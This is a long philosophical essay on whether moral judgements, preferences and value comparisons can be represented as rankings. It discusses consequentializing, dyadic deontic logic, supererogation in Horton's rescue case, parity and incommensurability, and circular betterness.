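Mark Schroeder raised a different problem in 2007. Consequentialism appeals to many people because it seems odd that doing what is best, in the ordinary sense of the word, could ever be wrong. Consequentializers rely instead on "best relative to Maria", which isn't ordinary English in the sense they need. It can't mean best *for* Maria, because she may have a much worse life if she refuses to push the man. Schroeder concludes that "better relative to" is a technical term, so nobody can find claims about it compelling before hearing a theory that explains it.

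On Portmore's account, one outcome can be better relative to Maria in the sense that she ought to prefer it. There are clear cases outside the dispute about killing. Dreier points out that it is fitting for one parent to prefer the safety of her own children, and for another to prefer the safety of his, even if neither thinks their own children matter more. This makes agent-relative rankings intelligible, but it doesn't restore consequentialism's special appeal. As Benjamin Sachs observed, a non-consequentialist can accept the same preferences and say that they follow from her duties.

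The reply also changes the meaning of the form claim. Maria might not actually prefer that Victor's victims die. The ranking represents only what she ought to prefer, so it still relies on an "ought", which now applies to her preference instead of her act.

### The same verdict for a different reason

W. D. Ross thought that promise-breaking is bad only because it is wrong. If so, a ranking that places broken promises low gives the right verdict but reverses the explanation, since it derives the wrongness from the badness. Portmore replies that non-consequentialists are the ones who reverse it, because reasons for doing something come from reasons for preferring what would happen if one did it.

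The case of the large man makes the dispute easier to judge. Christopher Howard objected in 2021 that a person who refuses to kill should do so because of the victim's value, not because she ought to prefer keeping her own hands clean. Portmore can reply that the two explanations are compatible. On this view, Maria owes the man respect, so she ought to prefer not to treat him as a mere means, and that is why pushing him is wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but the respect she owes him then explains so much that the ranking looks like an unnecessary middle step.

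Muñoz argues that consequentializers undermine their own reason for being consequentialists. Their reason is that an act can't be wrong if its outcome is best, which he says is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome. Pushing the man leads to fewer deaths, so to rank it below not pushing him, consequentializers have to say that killing is bad in itself. But Muñoz thinks pushing him counts as killing roughly because he was under no threat until Maria arrived, whereas the trolley already threatened the five. If that matters, an act is partly a response to a situation, and something other than its outcome can make it wrong.

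Portmore uses "produce" more broadly, so that an act produces itself, as when someone runs for its own sake. Every act then still aims at some outcome, but that claim rules out very little, and it is hard to see why it should make anyone a consequentialist. Paul Hurley's book *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* also traces the appeal of consequentialism to theories of action, according to the *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026).

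These objections count more against consequentialism as an explanation of moral rules than against the claim that the rules can be represented as rankings. Seth Lazar, for example, defends a deontological theory but rewrites it as a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory when people don't know all the facts. For this purpose, the ranking has to give the right verdicts when the facts are certain, but it doesn't have to reflect the reasons for them. Decision theory is harder to apply to an absolute rule, because the rule's ranking violates continuity, which expected utility theory requires.

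## Can a ranking say what is required, permitted or beyond duty?

The reader who told Armstrong that morality and preference are distinct took the point from *Axiology, Morality, Law*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. Alexander separates axiology, which compares how good states of the world are, from morality, which concerns the right thing to do. He compares murdering an annoying neighbour with not donating the money that would save a child in Uganda from parasitic worms. Either way, one person dies, and the child's death may be worse because the child probably had more years left. But most people think that not murdering is obligatory, while donating is supererogatory, meaning morally better than duty requires.

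Someone who consequentializes can count the murder itself as part of the outcome and rank it far below the missed donation. This gets the order right, but donating would rank above not donating, and not donating above murder, whether or not people have a duty to donate. To settle whether they have that duty, we need a line between what a person must do and what she may leave undone.

Alexander thinks people draw this line for practical reasons. In his view, moral rules reduce the unlimited demands of axiology to something ordinary people can follow. The world might be better if Maria gave away her whole income, but the rule requires only 10 per cent.

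He also thinks people can compensate for making the world worse, but not for breaking a moral rule. Maria can fly to Europe and pay to clean up the carbon. If she spits in a stranger's face, she can't compensate for that by donating to a fund that prevents spitting, even if the fund works. This counts against the scale claim, and Alexander says we don't really know how to convert one kind of point into the other. But he would break a promise to a friend if that cured cancer forever, so he must think some rate exists, at least for extreme cases.

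### Where "good" begins

Classifying options as "good" or "bad" also requires a line between the two. Maria's moral ranking, visit ≻ concert ~ home, doesn't show whether the visit is good or merely the least bad of three bad evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes two ways of deriving this line from the ranking. Both require a ranking of propositions that includes their negations, but Maria's ranking includes only the three evenings.

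Brogan proposed in 1919 that "good" means "better than its negation" and "bad" means "worse than its negation". These definitions fit Broome's example of remembering the corkscrew.

In 1966, Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa used a neutral point instead. They called a state of affairs indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. One example is presumably the hospital having an even number of windows. A state of affairs is good if it is better than some indifferent one, and bad if it is worse than one.

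These definitions can disagree. "Nobody on the ward is in pain" is better than its negation, so it is good by Brogan's definition. But we might think that the absence of pain has no value in itself and rank it level with the even number of windows. By Chisholm and Sosa's definition, it is then neither good nor bad. (It isn't indifferent either, because it is still better than its negation.)

Neither definition determines which options are required or permitted. If all of Maria's options are bad, she is still permitted to choose one of them, and if several are good, she might still be required to choose a particular one.

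### Duties from the best worlds

Silk's treatment of "must" and "may", which looks only at the best worlds in a ranking, belongs to a family of logics that goes back to the late 1960s. Bengt Hansson published an influential version in 1969, and Lewis gave his own in 1973. Parent's *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021) surveys the systems that followed. Their basic idea is that A is obligatory given B if A is true in all the best worlds where B is true, and permissible given B if A is true in at least one of those best worlds.

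Lewis (2000), in a 1974 paper reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, uses the example of a robbery to explain the role of the condition. You ought not to be robbed, so you ought not to be robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best of the remaining worlds you are helped.

Duties that apply only when someone has broken another duty are hard to represent without a ranking. In a puzzle Chisholm published in 1963, a man ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he doesn't go. Parent ranks the four possible worlds as follows.

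| Does he go? | Does he say he is coming? | Place in the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Best |
| Yes | No | In between |
| No | No | In between |
| No | Yes | Worst |

He goes in the best world of all, so he ought to go. In the best world in which he goes, he tells them, so if he goes, he ought to tell them. In the best world in which he stays at home, he keeps quiet and doesn't raise false hopes, so if he stays, he ought to keep quiet. If we only divided worlds into good and bad, both worlds in which he stays at home would be bad, and we couldn't say which he should choose.

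On this account, a conditional duty doesn't become unconditional when its condition comes true. The man stays at home, but it doesn't follow that he ought, without qualification, to keep quiet, because in the best world he goes and tells them. This seems right, since he shouldn't be able to escape one duty by breaking another. *On the Two Faces of Deontics* gives St Paul's advice as an example of the same structure. Paul thought it best to abstain from sex, but told people who couldn't abstain to marry, because it is "better to marry than to burn".

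#### What "best" means

The account has trouble if no world is best. Suppose that each world contains a finite number of happy people and that adding one more always makes the world better. Then no world is best, so every statement is trivially true in "all the best worlds", and the account implies that everything is obligatory.

Lewis's rule avoids this. It makes A obligatory given B if, for some world with both A and B, no world with B but without A is at least as good. The rule then makes it obligatory that there be more than one happy person, more than two, more than three, and so on. Any one of these duties can be met, but no world meets all of them. Lewis makes the same point with a more abstract example.

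The rule also matters if the ranking is incomplete. Suppose Maria has friends in two hospitals but time to visit only one, and the two resulting worlds can't be compared. By Brown's standard for incomplete rankings, she may make either visit, because neither outranks the other. Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, calls such options "maximal" and reserves "optimal" for an option that is at least as good as every other.

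Lewis's rule gives a very different result for the same ranking. No world without the first visit is at least as good as the world with it, so she ought to make the first visit, and by the same reasoning she ought to make the second. Lewis intended the rule for complete rankings, however. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) proves that complete and transitive rankings correspond to standard deontic logic, in which duties never conflict. If he puts no conditions on the ranking, he gets a weaker logic that allows conflicting duties.

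So even if we know exactly how Maria's options compare, we may not know whether she is free to choose or has two duties and can't fulfil both.

### Why nothing can be better than duty

If the ranking is complete, a person who has to choose a best option can never do more than her duty. Suppose Maria may stay out of a burning building, but running in to save a stranger would be better. Since she may only choose a best option, staying out must be one. But it can't be, because running in is better. So either she has to run in, or running in is no better than staying out.

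Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, traces this puzzle to Joseph Raz, who asked in 1975 how someone can be free not to do what reason requires. Fritts and Miller (2020), in *Must we be perfect?*, accept that nothing is supererogatory. This is a large commitment, because it implies that anyone who has risked her life for a stranger either was required to do so or did nothing better than staying out of danger.

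### The price of two arms

A case Joe Horton published in 2017 makes the problem harder. Two children will die unless Maria helps them, and she can help only by sacrificing both her arms.

Suppose a woman can save only one of two dying children, and doing so would cost her both arms. She may save that child or do nothing, since nobody has to give up both arms. Suppose instead that she could also save both children at the same cost. She still may do nothing, but it seems wrong to save only one, because she would be letting the other child die without sparing herself anything.

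No complete and transitive ranking can produce these verdicts if Maria has to choose a best option:

1. When she can only do nothing or save one child, she may do either. Both options are therefore best, so they tie.
2. When she can also save both, saving one is wrong, so something must rank above it. Doing nothing only ties with it, so saving both must rank above it.
3. By transitivity, saving both also ranks above doing nothing.
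4. Doing nothing is therefore wrong as well, which contradicts the verdict that she may do nothing.

The verdicts violate both Sen's property beta and the dominance condition in Brown's theorem. Under property beta, if two options are both permissible in one choice, adding options can't make one of them wrong while the other stays permissible.

Muñoz points out that the verdicts satisfy two related principles. Property alpha holds that removing other options never makes a permissible option wrong. Property gamma holds that if an option is permissible in each of several choices, it is permissible when we combine those choices into one. Sen showed that if both principles hold, we can work out what is permissible by comparing options in pairs, because an option is wrong exactly when some single alternative rules it out. In the rescue case, saving both rules out saving one, and no other option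 rules out another.

An incomplete ranking can represent this by placing saving both above saving one and leaving doing nothing uncompared with either. If Maria may choose any option that no other available option ranks above, she may do nothing or save both, but not save only one. If she can't save both, no available option ranks above saving one, so she may do that too.

But this ranking doesn't place saving a child above doing nothing. If it also ranked saving both above doing nothing, Maria would have a better option than doing nothing and would have to sacrifice her arms. So an incomplete ranking can make the rescue optional but not supererogatory.

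#### If she is not going to save both

Horton was mainly worried about discouraging a partial rescue. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, explains the worry as follows. Suppose Maria dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that she ought to save neither rather than save one, which is surely bad advice.

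Horton's solution makes her duty depend on what she is willing to do. If she isn't willing to save either child, she may do nothing, but if she is willing to lose her arms to save one, she ought to save both. Pummer objects that heroic acts would then never be supererogatory, because everyone who performs one was willing to. He also describes someone who is equally willing to sacrifice her arms or keep them, and who keeps them. On Horton's view she acts wrongly, while a person who was never willing to help does nothing wrong. It would be odd if people had weaker duties because they were less willing to help.

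Pummer denies that the bad advice follows from the two verdicts. He thinks that if Maria isn't going to save both children, she may still save one. In his more extreme example, pressing either of two buttons saves a hundred children and drops the rescuer into red-hot coals. One of the buttons also saves another child's foot. It seems wrong to press the button that doesn't save the foot, since the other is no worse for the rescuer. But it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to save the foot that she ought to let the hundred children die.

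The ranking-based logic already gives Pummer's answer if we use the incomplete ranking. If Maria doesn't save both, she can do nothing or save one, and neither ranks above the other, so she may do either. Pummer contrasts this with a person who can say something nice, something nasty or nothing. If she won't say something nice, she ought to say nothing, and a ranking can explain this by placing silence above the nasty remark.

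### One ranking for morality and one for everything

Many people will still want to say that saving one child is better than saving none. But in Horton's case, saving none is permissible and saving only one isn't, so they have to give up the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. Sven Ove Hansson proposed this principle as a basis for deontic logic in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (2002).

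Portmore's solution, developed in his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, ranks Maria's options twice, first by her moral reasons alone and then by all her reasons, including her reasons for keeping her arms. An option is wrong if some alternative ranks above it on both rankings. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Option | Moral reasons | Cost to Maria | All reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
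| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save one | 5 | −12 | −7 |
| Save both | 10 | −12 | −2 |

Saving both ranks above saving one by moral reasons and by all reasons, so saving only one is wrong. Saving both ranks above doing nothing by moral reasons but below it by all reasons, so Maria may do nothing. If the rescue would only bruise her, say −1, the totals would be 0 for doing nothing, 4 for saving one and 9 for saving both. Saving both would then rank above doing nothing on both rankings, so she would have to save both.

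This seems to match what people think about rescues that require large or small sacrifices, and Portmore can also say that the rescue is morally better than doing nothing. Each of his rankings can be complete and transitive. But constructing the ranking by all reasons requires deciding how much a child's life weighs against a pair of arms, so his solution depends on at least a rough version of the scale claim.

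A complete ranking by all reasons also has the awkward consequence that Maria has more reason overall to save nobody than to save one child. Doing nothing has to rank at least as high as saving both, or it would be wrong, and saving both ranks above saving one. Derek Parfit avoided this by denying that the reasons for self-sacrifice are stronger than, weaker than or exactly as strong as the reasons for self-preservation, but then we can't say that saving one is better overall than doing nothing.

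#### Permissions that are not reasons

Muñoz prefers to keep a single kind of reason and add prerogatives, which can justify an option without making it better. On this view, an option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the option's own reasons and prerogative combined.

| Option | Reasons | Prerogative | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
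| Save both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The reasons for saving both (10) outweigh everything in favour of saving one (5), but not everything in favour of doing nothing (11). Saving one is therefore wrong and doing nothing is permissible, even though there is more reason to save one than to do nothing. Muñoz accepts this and gives up the common assumption that wrong acts are always worse than permissible ones.

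But one prerogative per option isn't enough, as an earlier case from Frances Kamm shows. Suppose Maria has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a collapsing building on the way. She may break her promise in order to save someone's life, even if she would lose her arms. She may also do nothing rather than lose her arms, but she may not do nothing rather than keep her promise. If doing nothing always came with a prerogative of 10, she would be permitted to skip lunch and do nothing.

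Muñoz answers that prerogatives depend on which options are being compared. Maria has a prerogative to do nothing rather than save a life, because saving the life would crush her arms. She may also save the life rather than keep her lunch promise. But she may not do nothing rather than keep the promise, because keeping it wouldn't injure her arms. These judgements are common sense, but together they mean that "Maria may do this rather than that" isn't a transitive relation.

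An incomplete ranking still reproduces all the verdicts. If Maria can keep her promise, do nothing, save one or save both, the ranking needs only two comparisons: keeping the promise is above doing nothing, and saving both is above saving one. But it can't explain why she may do nothing in one choice and not in another, because it leaves out the harm to her arms, which makes the difference.

### Good enough

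A simpler way to represent supererogation is to keep one complete ranking and add a threshold. Every option above the threshold is permissible, and some permissible options are better than others. McNamara's *Must I Do What I Ought?* supports something like this by arguing that "must" and "ought" differ in meaning. Maria may say that she ought to phone her aunt without thinking that she must. His *Supplement to Deontic Logic* (2010) combines an ordering of worlds with a separate test of which worlds are acceptable. Maria must do whatever she does in every acceptable world, and she goes beyond duty when she does more than the acceptable minimum.

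This works for a simple choice between saving a stranger and staying safe. But Muñoz points out that it fails in Horton's case wherever we draw the line. Saving one child ranks above doing nothing, so if doing nothing is good enough, saving one is too. This holds even if the line depends on the available options, as in Brown's example of a theory that requires 80 per cent of the best available well-being.

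Another suggestion is to give each option a range of values instead of a single point, and to call an option wrong only if its whole range lies below that of some alternative. This can handle Horton's case if doing nothing gets a very wide range. According to Muñoz, it can't handle the choice with all four options. The range for keeping the promise must lie wholly above the range for doing nothing, and the range for saving both wholly above the range for saving one. The next step in the proof is to compare the lower ends of the ranges for keeping the promise and saving both.

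- If keeping the promise has the higher lower end, or the two are equal, its range also lies wholly above the range for saving one. Maria then may not break her promise to save a life.
- If saving both has the higher lower end, its range also lies wholly above the range for doing nothing. Maria then has to sacrifice her arms.

A defender of the line could instead say that saving one child becomes worse than doing nothing when Maria could have saved both. Seth Lazar and Christian Barry propose that the extra option creates a new moral reason against saving only one. The idea isn't absurd, because letting a child die for no reason is bad, and by saving only one, Maria does that only if she could have saved both. But the order of two options would then depend on whether a third is available. Muñoz adds that the idea doesn't carry over to Kamm's case. When Maria can keep her promise, doing nothing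 and saving a life both become ways of breaking it, so both should get worse by the same amount, but only doing nothing becomes wrong.

### Only better and worse

Alastair Norcross, who defends scalar consequentialism in *Morality by Degrees*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between right and wrong acts. On his view, the basic moral facts are which acts are better than others, and by how much. Suppose there were a duty to give away 10 per cent of one's income. Raising a donation from 9 per cent to 10 would turn a wrong act into a right one. Raising it from 10 per cent to 11 might do just as much good, but would not affect whether the donor had done her duty. Norcross sees no reason why the first increase should matter so much more. He allows that people can call an act right when it is at least as good as some alternative they have in mind, but that alternative varies with the conversation.

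For a scalar consequentialist, saving both children in Horton's case is best, saving one is next and doing nothing is worst, and there is no further question about which of these is wrong. On this view, all basic moral judgements are comparisons, so the form claim holds for them. But Norcross gets this result by denying that judgements about what people must do are basic, and those are the judgements that were hard to fit into a ranking. Someone who believes that murder is forbidden, and not just much worse than the alternatives, will think he has left something out.

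Norcross can reply that it is useful to blame murderers severely and non-donors mildly, if at all. This explains much of why we treat them differently, and it resembles Alexander's view that moral rules exist to be followed by people of limited energy. The reply works less well for the rescue. If Maria sacrifices her arms and leaves the second child behind, that child's parents can reasonably ask her why. They have much less to complain about if she keeps her arms and saves nobody, even though their child still dies and the outcome is worse overall. Norcross could say that in the first case she could have done better without sacrificing anything more. That is true, but it requires him to rank her options by how much she would sacrifice as well as by how good the outcome would be, and the two rankings differ.

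## What if two things cannot be ranked, or the ranking runs in a circle?

An incomplete ranking gave the usual verdicts in the rescue case only because it did not compare saving a child with doing nothing. Someone could object that any two options can be compared, because if neither is better, they must be equally good.

The small-improvement argument is a reply to this objection. Suppose Maria is choosing between a career in banking and one in interior design. She knows a lot about both, and neither seems better to her. The bank then adds a small yearly bonus to its offer.

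1. Neither banking nor design is better than the other.
2. Banking with the bonus is better than banking without it.
3. Banking with the bonus is still not better than design.
4. If banking and design were equally good, anything better than banking would also be better than design. Banking with the bonus would then be better than design, which contradicts step 3.

So the two careers aren't equally good. Lengths work differently, because if two planks are equally long, adding a millimetre to one makes it longer than the other.

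Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, call this the most influential argument for incommensurability, which they take to mean that none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" definitely applies. They note that decision theorists have discussed a similar argument about preferences since the 1950s. The argument also applies to moral choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. If neither choice was better, a slightly safer route to Britain would hardly have made joining the better choice.

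Some people in Maria's position must simply not know which career is better. But Maria could learn every detail about both jobs and still be unable to rank them, and it's hard to say what fact she would then be missing.

### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

In 1986 Joseph Raz used the small-improvement pattern as a test and concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true. He also thought that refusing to compare is part of what it is to have some relationships. Someone who would consider selling time with her husband for the right price doesn't quite have the relationship that most married people hope for. If Raz is right, the scale claim fails for these goods, because people can't put a price on them and still have them.

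Chang (2002) argues instead, in *The possibility of parity*, that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In a case like Maria's, a terrible banking job with low pay and long hours would be clearly worse than the design career, and so comparable with it. Many small improvements, each in a single respect, could turn that job into the one Maria was offered. It seems that one small improvement can't make a comparable job incomparable, so the job she was offered is also comparable with design, even though it is neither better, worse nor equally good.

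Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain of small steps looks like the ancient argument that removing grains of sand one at a time never turns a heap into something else. That argument fails because "heap" is vague, and Elson thinks "comparable" is vague too. This is a serious problem for the chain, but careers could still be on a par for some other reason.

Broome thinks vagueness explains all such cases. If we arrange the possible banking jobs from worst to best, the worst are definitely worse than design and the best are definitely better. For the jobs in between, he thinks it is vague whether banking or design is better, just as it is vague which shades between purple and red are redder than a reddish orange. On a standard theory of vagueness, a vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of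 them. A banking job in the middle is better than design on some precise meanings of "better" and worse on others. The small-improvement argument then fails at step 1, because it isn't definitely true that neither career is better.

Broome used to support this with a "collapsing principle". Under this principle, if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B isn't better than A, then B is definitely better than A. He now accepts that a case of Elson's refutes it as a general rule. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. But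 Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, still defends the view that these cases are vague, without using the principle.

Chang's chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's book gives a reason to doubt this view. If it's vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald and there is nothing left to find out, but if Maria decides to call banking better, she still hasn't settled how the careers compare. Chang says this isn't only because careers matter so much, since a teacher who declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful hasn't settled anything either. This seems a good objection to the idea that Maria's problem is only about words. It is weaker against the idea that the vagueness is in the world, though Chang means it to apply there too.

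#### Losing the bonus

Broome and Chang also disagree about sequences of choices. Suppose that on Monday Maria turns down banking with the bonus and chooses design. On Tuesday the bank repeats its offer without the bonus, and she accepts. Neither choice seems wrong, yet she ends up with a job that is definitely worse than one she could have had.

Broome thinks vagueness explains what went wrong. On any precise meaning of "better", either banking with the bonus is better than design, or design is at least as good and therefore better than banking without the bonus. So Maria definitely made a wrong choice on one of the two days, even if it isn't definite which. Chang replies that she did nothing wrong. People change direction in life, often giving something up, and Chang thinks hard choices are the points at which they may do so.

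The two views are closer than this suggests, because Broome accepts that on Tuesday Maria may regret her earlier choice and reasonably decide to reverse it, even if she loses the bonus. He adds only that she has then made a mistake somewhere. We could not easily choose between the theories on this evidence, but the form claim doesn't require us to, because on all three diagnoses a single complete ranking misrepresents how the careers compare.

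### When more than one preference is fitting

Parity seems easier to understand if we define value through preference. According to the fitting-attitude analysis, which goes back at least to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, a thing is good if it is fitting to favour it, and better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. Joshua Gert observed that "fitting" could mean either that a preference is rationally required or that it is rationally permitted. Maria is rationally required to prefer one career if it is better, but if the careers are on a par, she may rationally prefer either.

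Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, turns this idea into a model. He starts with the set of all preference rankings that it would be rationally permissible to have. Each must be transitive, but it can be incomplete. He then defines the value relations as follows:

- X is better than Y if every permissible ranking puts X above Y.
- X and Y are equally good if every permissible ranking puts them level.
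- X and Y are on a par if some permissible ranking puts X above Y and another puts Y above X.
- X and Y are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them uncompared.

Suppose that exactly three rankings of Maria's options are permissible.

| Permissible ranking | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Banking with bonus | Banking | Design |
| B | Banking with bonus | Design | Banking |
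| C | Design | Banking with bonus | Banking |

Banking with the bonus is above banking in all three rankings, so it is better. Design is above banking in B and C but below it in A, so those two are on a par. Design is above banking with the bonus only in C, so those two are also on a par. The model thus produces the relations in the small-improvement argument from three ordinary rankings.

Gert's own model gives each option a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counts one option as better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Rabinowicz shows that this fails if a small bonus can improve either of two careers without making it better than the other career with no bonus. If adding the bonus moves each career's whole range above its original range, then at least one career with the bonus also has a range wholly above the other's original range, and so counts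 as better. Ranges of values failed for the same reason in the case of the lunch promise and the rescue.

In Rabinowicz's model, it can be rationally permissible to prefer X to Y, to prefer Y to X, to be indifferent, or to have no preference. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two items. Some may never occur. A colleague suggested to him that it is rationally permissible to prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but not to be indifferent. Strict incomparability, where the only permissible attitude is to have no preference, may be rare except between very different kinds of thing, such as a person and a state of affairs. Rabinowicz considers the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who has to choose which of her two children will live. It may be wrong for her to prefer either child and wrong to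 be indifferent, but he wonders whether these attitudes would be irrational or immoral.

#### One ranking or a set of them

On this account, value judgements and preferences differ in form. If Maria prefers design and Joseph prefers banking, one ranking can represent each person's preferences. But they may both judge that the two careers are on a par, and we need a set of at least two rankings to represent that judgement. If we recorded only that Maria ranks design first, we couldn't tell whether she thinks everyone should.

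We could summarise the set of permissible rankings in one incomplete ranking, which puts X above Y only when every ranking in the set does. This leaves design and banking uncompared, but it would also do so if they were strictly incomparable, so it doesn't distinguish Chang's diagnosis from Raz's. Erik Carlson has tried to recover the distinction by defining parity through how two items compare with third items. Rabinowicz replies that this can't work when there are no third items, since it might still be permissible to prefer either of the two. His reply is fair for very short lists, but it leaves open whether a long enough incomplete ranking could hold all the information.

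Silk also used sets of rankings, but to represent a person who hasn't made up her mind. Maria has made up hers, and thinks that more than one preference is reasonable. On Broome's view, the rankings would be different ways of making "better" precise. We therefore learn nothing from a set of rankings until someone says what its members stand for.

The fitting-attitude analysis has its own problems. Suppose Maria's friend is sick, and a donor will pay for the friend's operation if Maria comes to prefer dishwater to coffee. Perhaps she then ought to prefer dishwater, but the offer doesn't make dishwater any better. Rabinowicz accepts that the analysis must somehow exclude such cases.

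Parity also fits badly with the claim that preferring something is the same as judging it better. On that view, anyone who preferred one of two careers on a par would be making a false judgement, and it's hard to see how reason could permit that. Rabinowicz instead treats a preference as a disposition to make a reasoned choice, which also keeps him from defining "better" in terms of itself.

### Three boxes of ornaments

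Rabinowicz admits another weakness in his model. Betterness is transitive in it only because every permissible preference ranking is, and many philosophers think the transitivity of "better" is more certain than the transitivity of permissible preferences. Rabinowicz's *Value Relations Revisited* responds to various objections by reinterpreting preference. According to Broome, to prefer X to Y now means to favour X more than Y. Nobody can favour X more than Y, Y more than Z and Z more than X at the same time, so this definition rules out circular preferences.

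However, people's comparisons sometimes seem to run in circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that George Schumm published in 1987. Someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. To see how a circle can arise, suppose she likes bright balls but doesn't notice a difference in brightness of only one unit.

| Box | Red | Green | Blue |
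| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When she compares boxes 1 and 2, she notices only that box 1 has the brighter red ball, so she prefers box 1. Between boxes 2 and 3 she notices only the green balls and prefers box 2. Between boxes 3 and 1 she notices only the blue balls and prefers box 3. Her preferences are therefore

box 1 ≻ box 2 ≻ box 3 ≻ box 1.

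With these numbers, the circle comes from her eyesight. The brightness in each box adds up to 3, so someone who saw every difference and cared only about the total would be indifferent among them. The example shows that people can have circular preferences, but not that they could still have them if they were fully informed and rational.

#### The money pump

The best-known argument that circular preferences are irrational is that a dealer could exploit someone who has them. Suppose a buyer prefers box 3 to box 1, box 2 to box 3, and box 1 to box 2, and will pay 10 cents to swap her box for one she prefers. If she starts with box 1, she pays to swap it for box 3, then box 3 for box 2, then box 2 for box 1. She now has the box she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

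The pump works only under certain assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two: that she can compare packages of boxes and money, and that the next swap is still worth some amount to her, however much she has already paid. The simple version also assumes that she doesn't foresee the later swaps. A buyer who did might refuse the first one, so Johan Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have designed a pump that works on people who plan ahead.

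Broome points out that the money pump counts against circular preferences only because of their results. When Maria lost her bonus, she also ended up with less than she could have had, though her preferences weren't circular. If Chang is right that Maria did nothing wrong, a bad result doesn't by itself show that someone was irrational. But Maria was free to refuse the bank's second offer because she had no preference for it, while the buyer has to accept each swap if she follows her preferences. So a defender of gaps can still accept the money pump as an argument against circular preferences.

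Even a perfect money pump would be an argument about preferences, and it wouldn't directly show that betterness can't run in a circle.

### From torture to a headache

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that betterness itself isn't transitive. Their spectrum arguments use a long series of experiences and assume that people could live long enough to have them. The series begins with a year of torture. The next experience is slightly less painful but lasts a hundred years, the one after that is slightly less painful again but lasts ten thousand, and so on, until the last is a mild headache that lasts an enormously long time.

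Each experience seems worse than the one before, because it lasts a hundred times as long and is only slightly less painful. If these judgements are right and "worse than" is transitive, the headache is worse than the year of torture, which many people find unbelievable. We therefore have to reject the judgement that the headache is not worse, one of the judgements about the steps, or transitivity. Rachels and Temkin reject transitivity.

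Similar arguments arise when the harms fall on different people. Andersson and Herlitz mention one concluding that curing enough headaches would be better than saving a life. They also point out that incommensurability can block such arguments. If neither experience is worse than the other at some step, the argument fails there and we can keep transitivity.

It's hard to believe this of any particular step, but vagueness makes it easier. On each precise meaning of "worse", some step fails to make things worse, though a different one on each meaning. Then it is definitely false that every step makes things worse, although there is no step of which this is definitely false. This is how many philosophers treat heaps of sand, and it seems less costly than giving up transitivity. (We might also doubt that anyone can really imagine a headache that lasts for billions of years.)

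Broome gives a more general reply, that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If being better means having more goodness, and A has more goodness than B, and B more than C, then A has more than C. Donald Davidson argued similarly about preference, comparing it to length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with numbers, so we should interpret "longer than" and "preferred to" so that both are transitive.

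But some comparatives do run in a circle. If we go the shorter way round the globe each time, Tokyo is further east than London, San Francisco is further east than Tokyo, and London is further east than San Francisco. Broome could answer that "further east" only describes how two places are related, not an amount of eastness that each place has in itself. Temkin can say the same about "better". He thinks that what matters in a comparison may depend on what we are comparing, so that intensity decides between torture and a headache, while duration decides between pains of similar intensity. Each experience would then have no single amount of goodness.

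So Broome's argument is convincing if options have amounts of goodness, but Temkin denies that they do. The argument still shows how much Temkin has to give up. On his view, we can't infer how A compares with C from knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C, and someone who had to choose among all three might find that each is worse than another.

### Which troubles set the three apart

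Gaps occur in preferences, moral judgements and comparisons of value, so they are no reason to think that the three differ in form. They count only against representing the three with complete rankings. This does rule out utility functions, even ordinal ones, as Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*.

Circles are a bigger problem than gaps, because no transitive ranking, complete or incomplete, can contain every comparison in a circle. They too can occur in values, preferences or moral judgements. Maria could compare the pains in the series in a circle when choosing for herself, deciding whom to help, or judging which life contains more suffering.

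The differences appear when we ask what to do about a gap or a circle. Maria can sometimes close a gap in her preferences by making up her mind, but deciding that design is better doesn't make it better. Chang thinks Maria could gain a new reason to choose design by committing herself to it, but she would then have changed what there is to compare. If Maria's preferences are circular, an accurate description of them has to be circular too, however irrational they are. But if she judges that three pains are each worse than the next in a circle, and Broome is right about "worse", then at least one of her judgements is false, and an accurate description of how bad the pains are would leave it out.

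## Do people's moral judgements behave like rankings in experiments?

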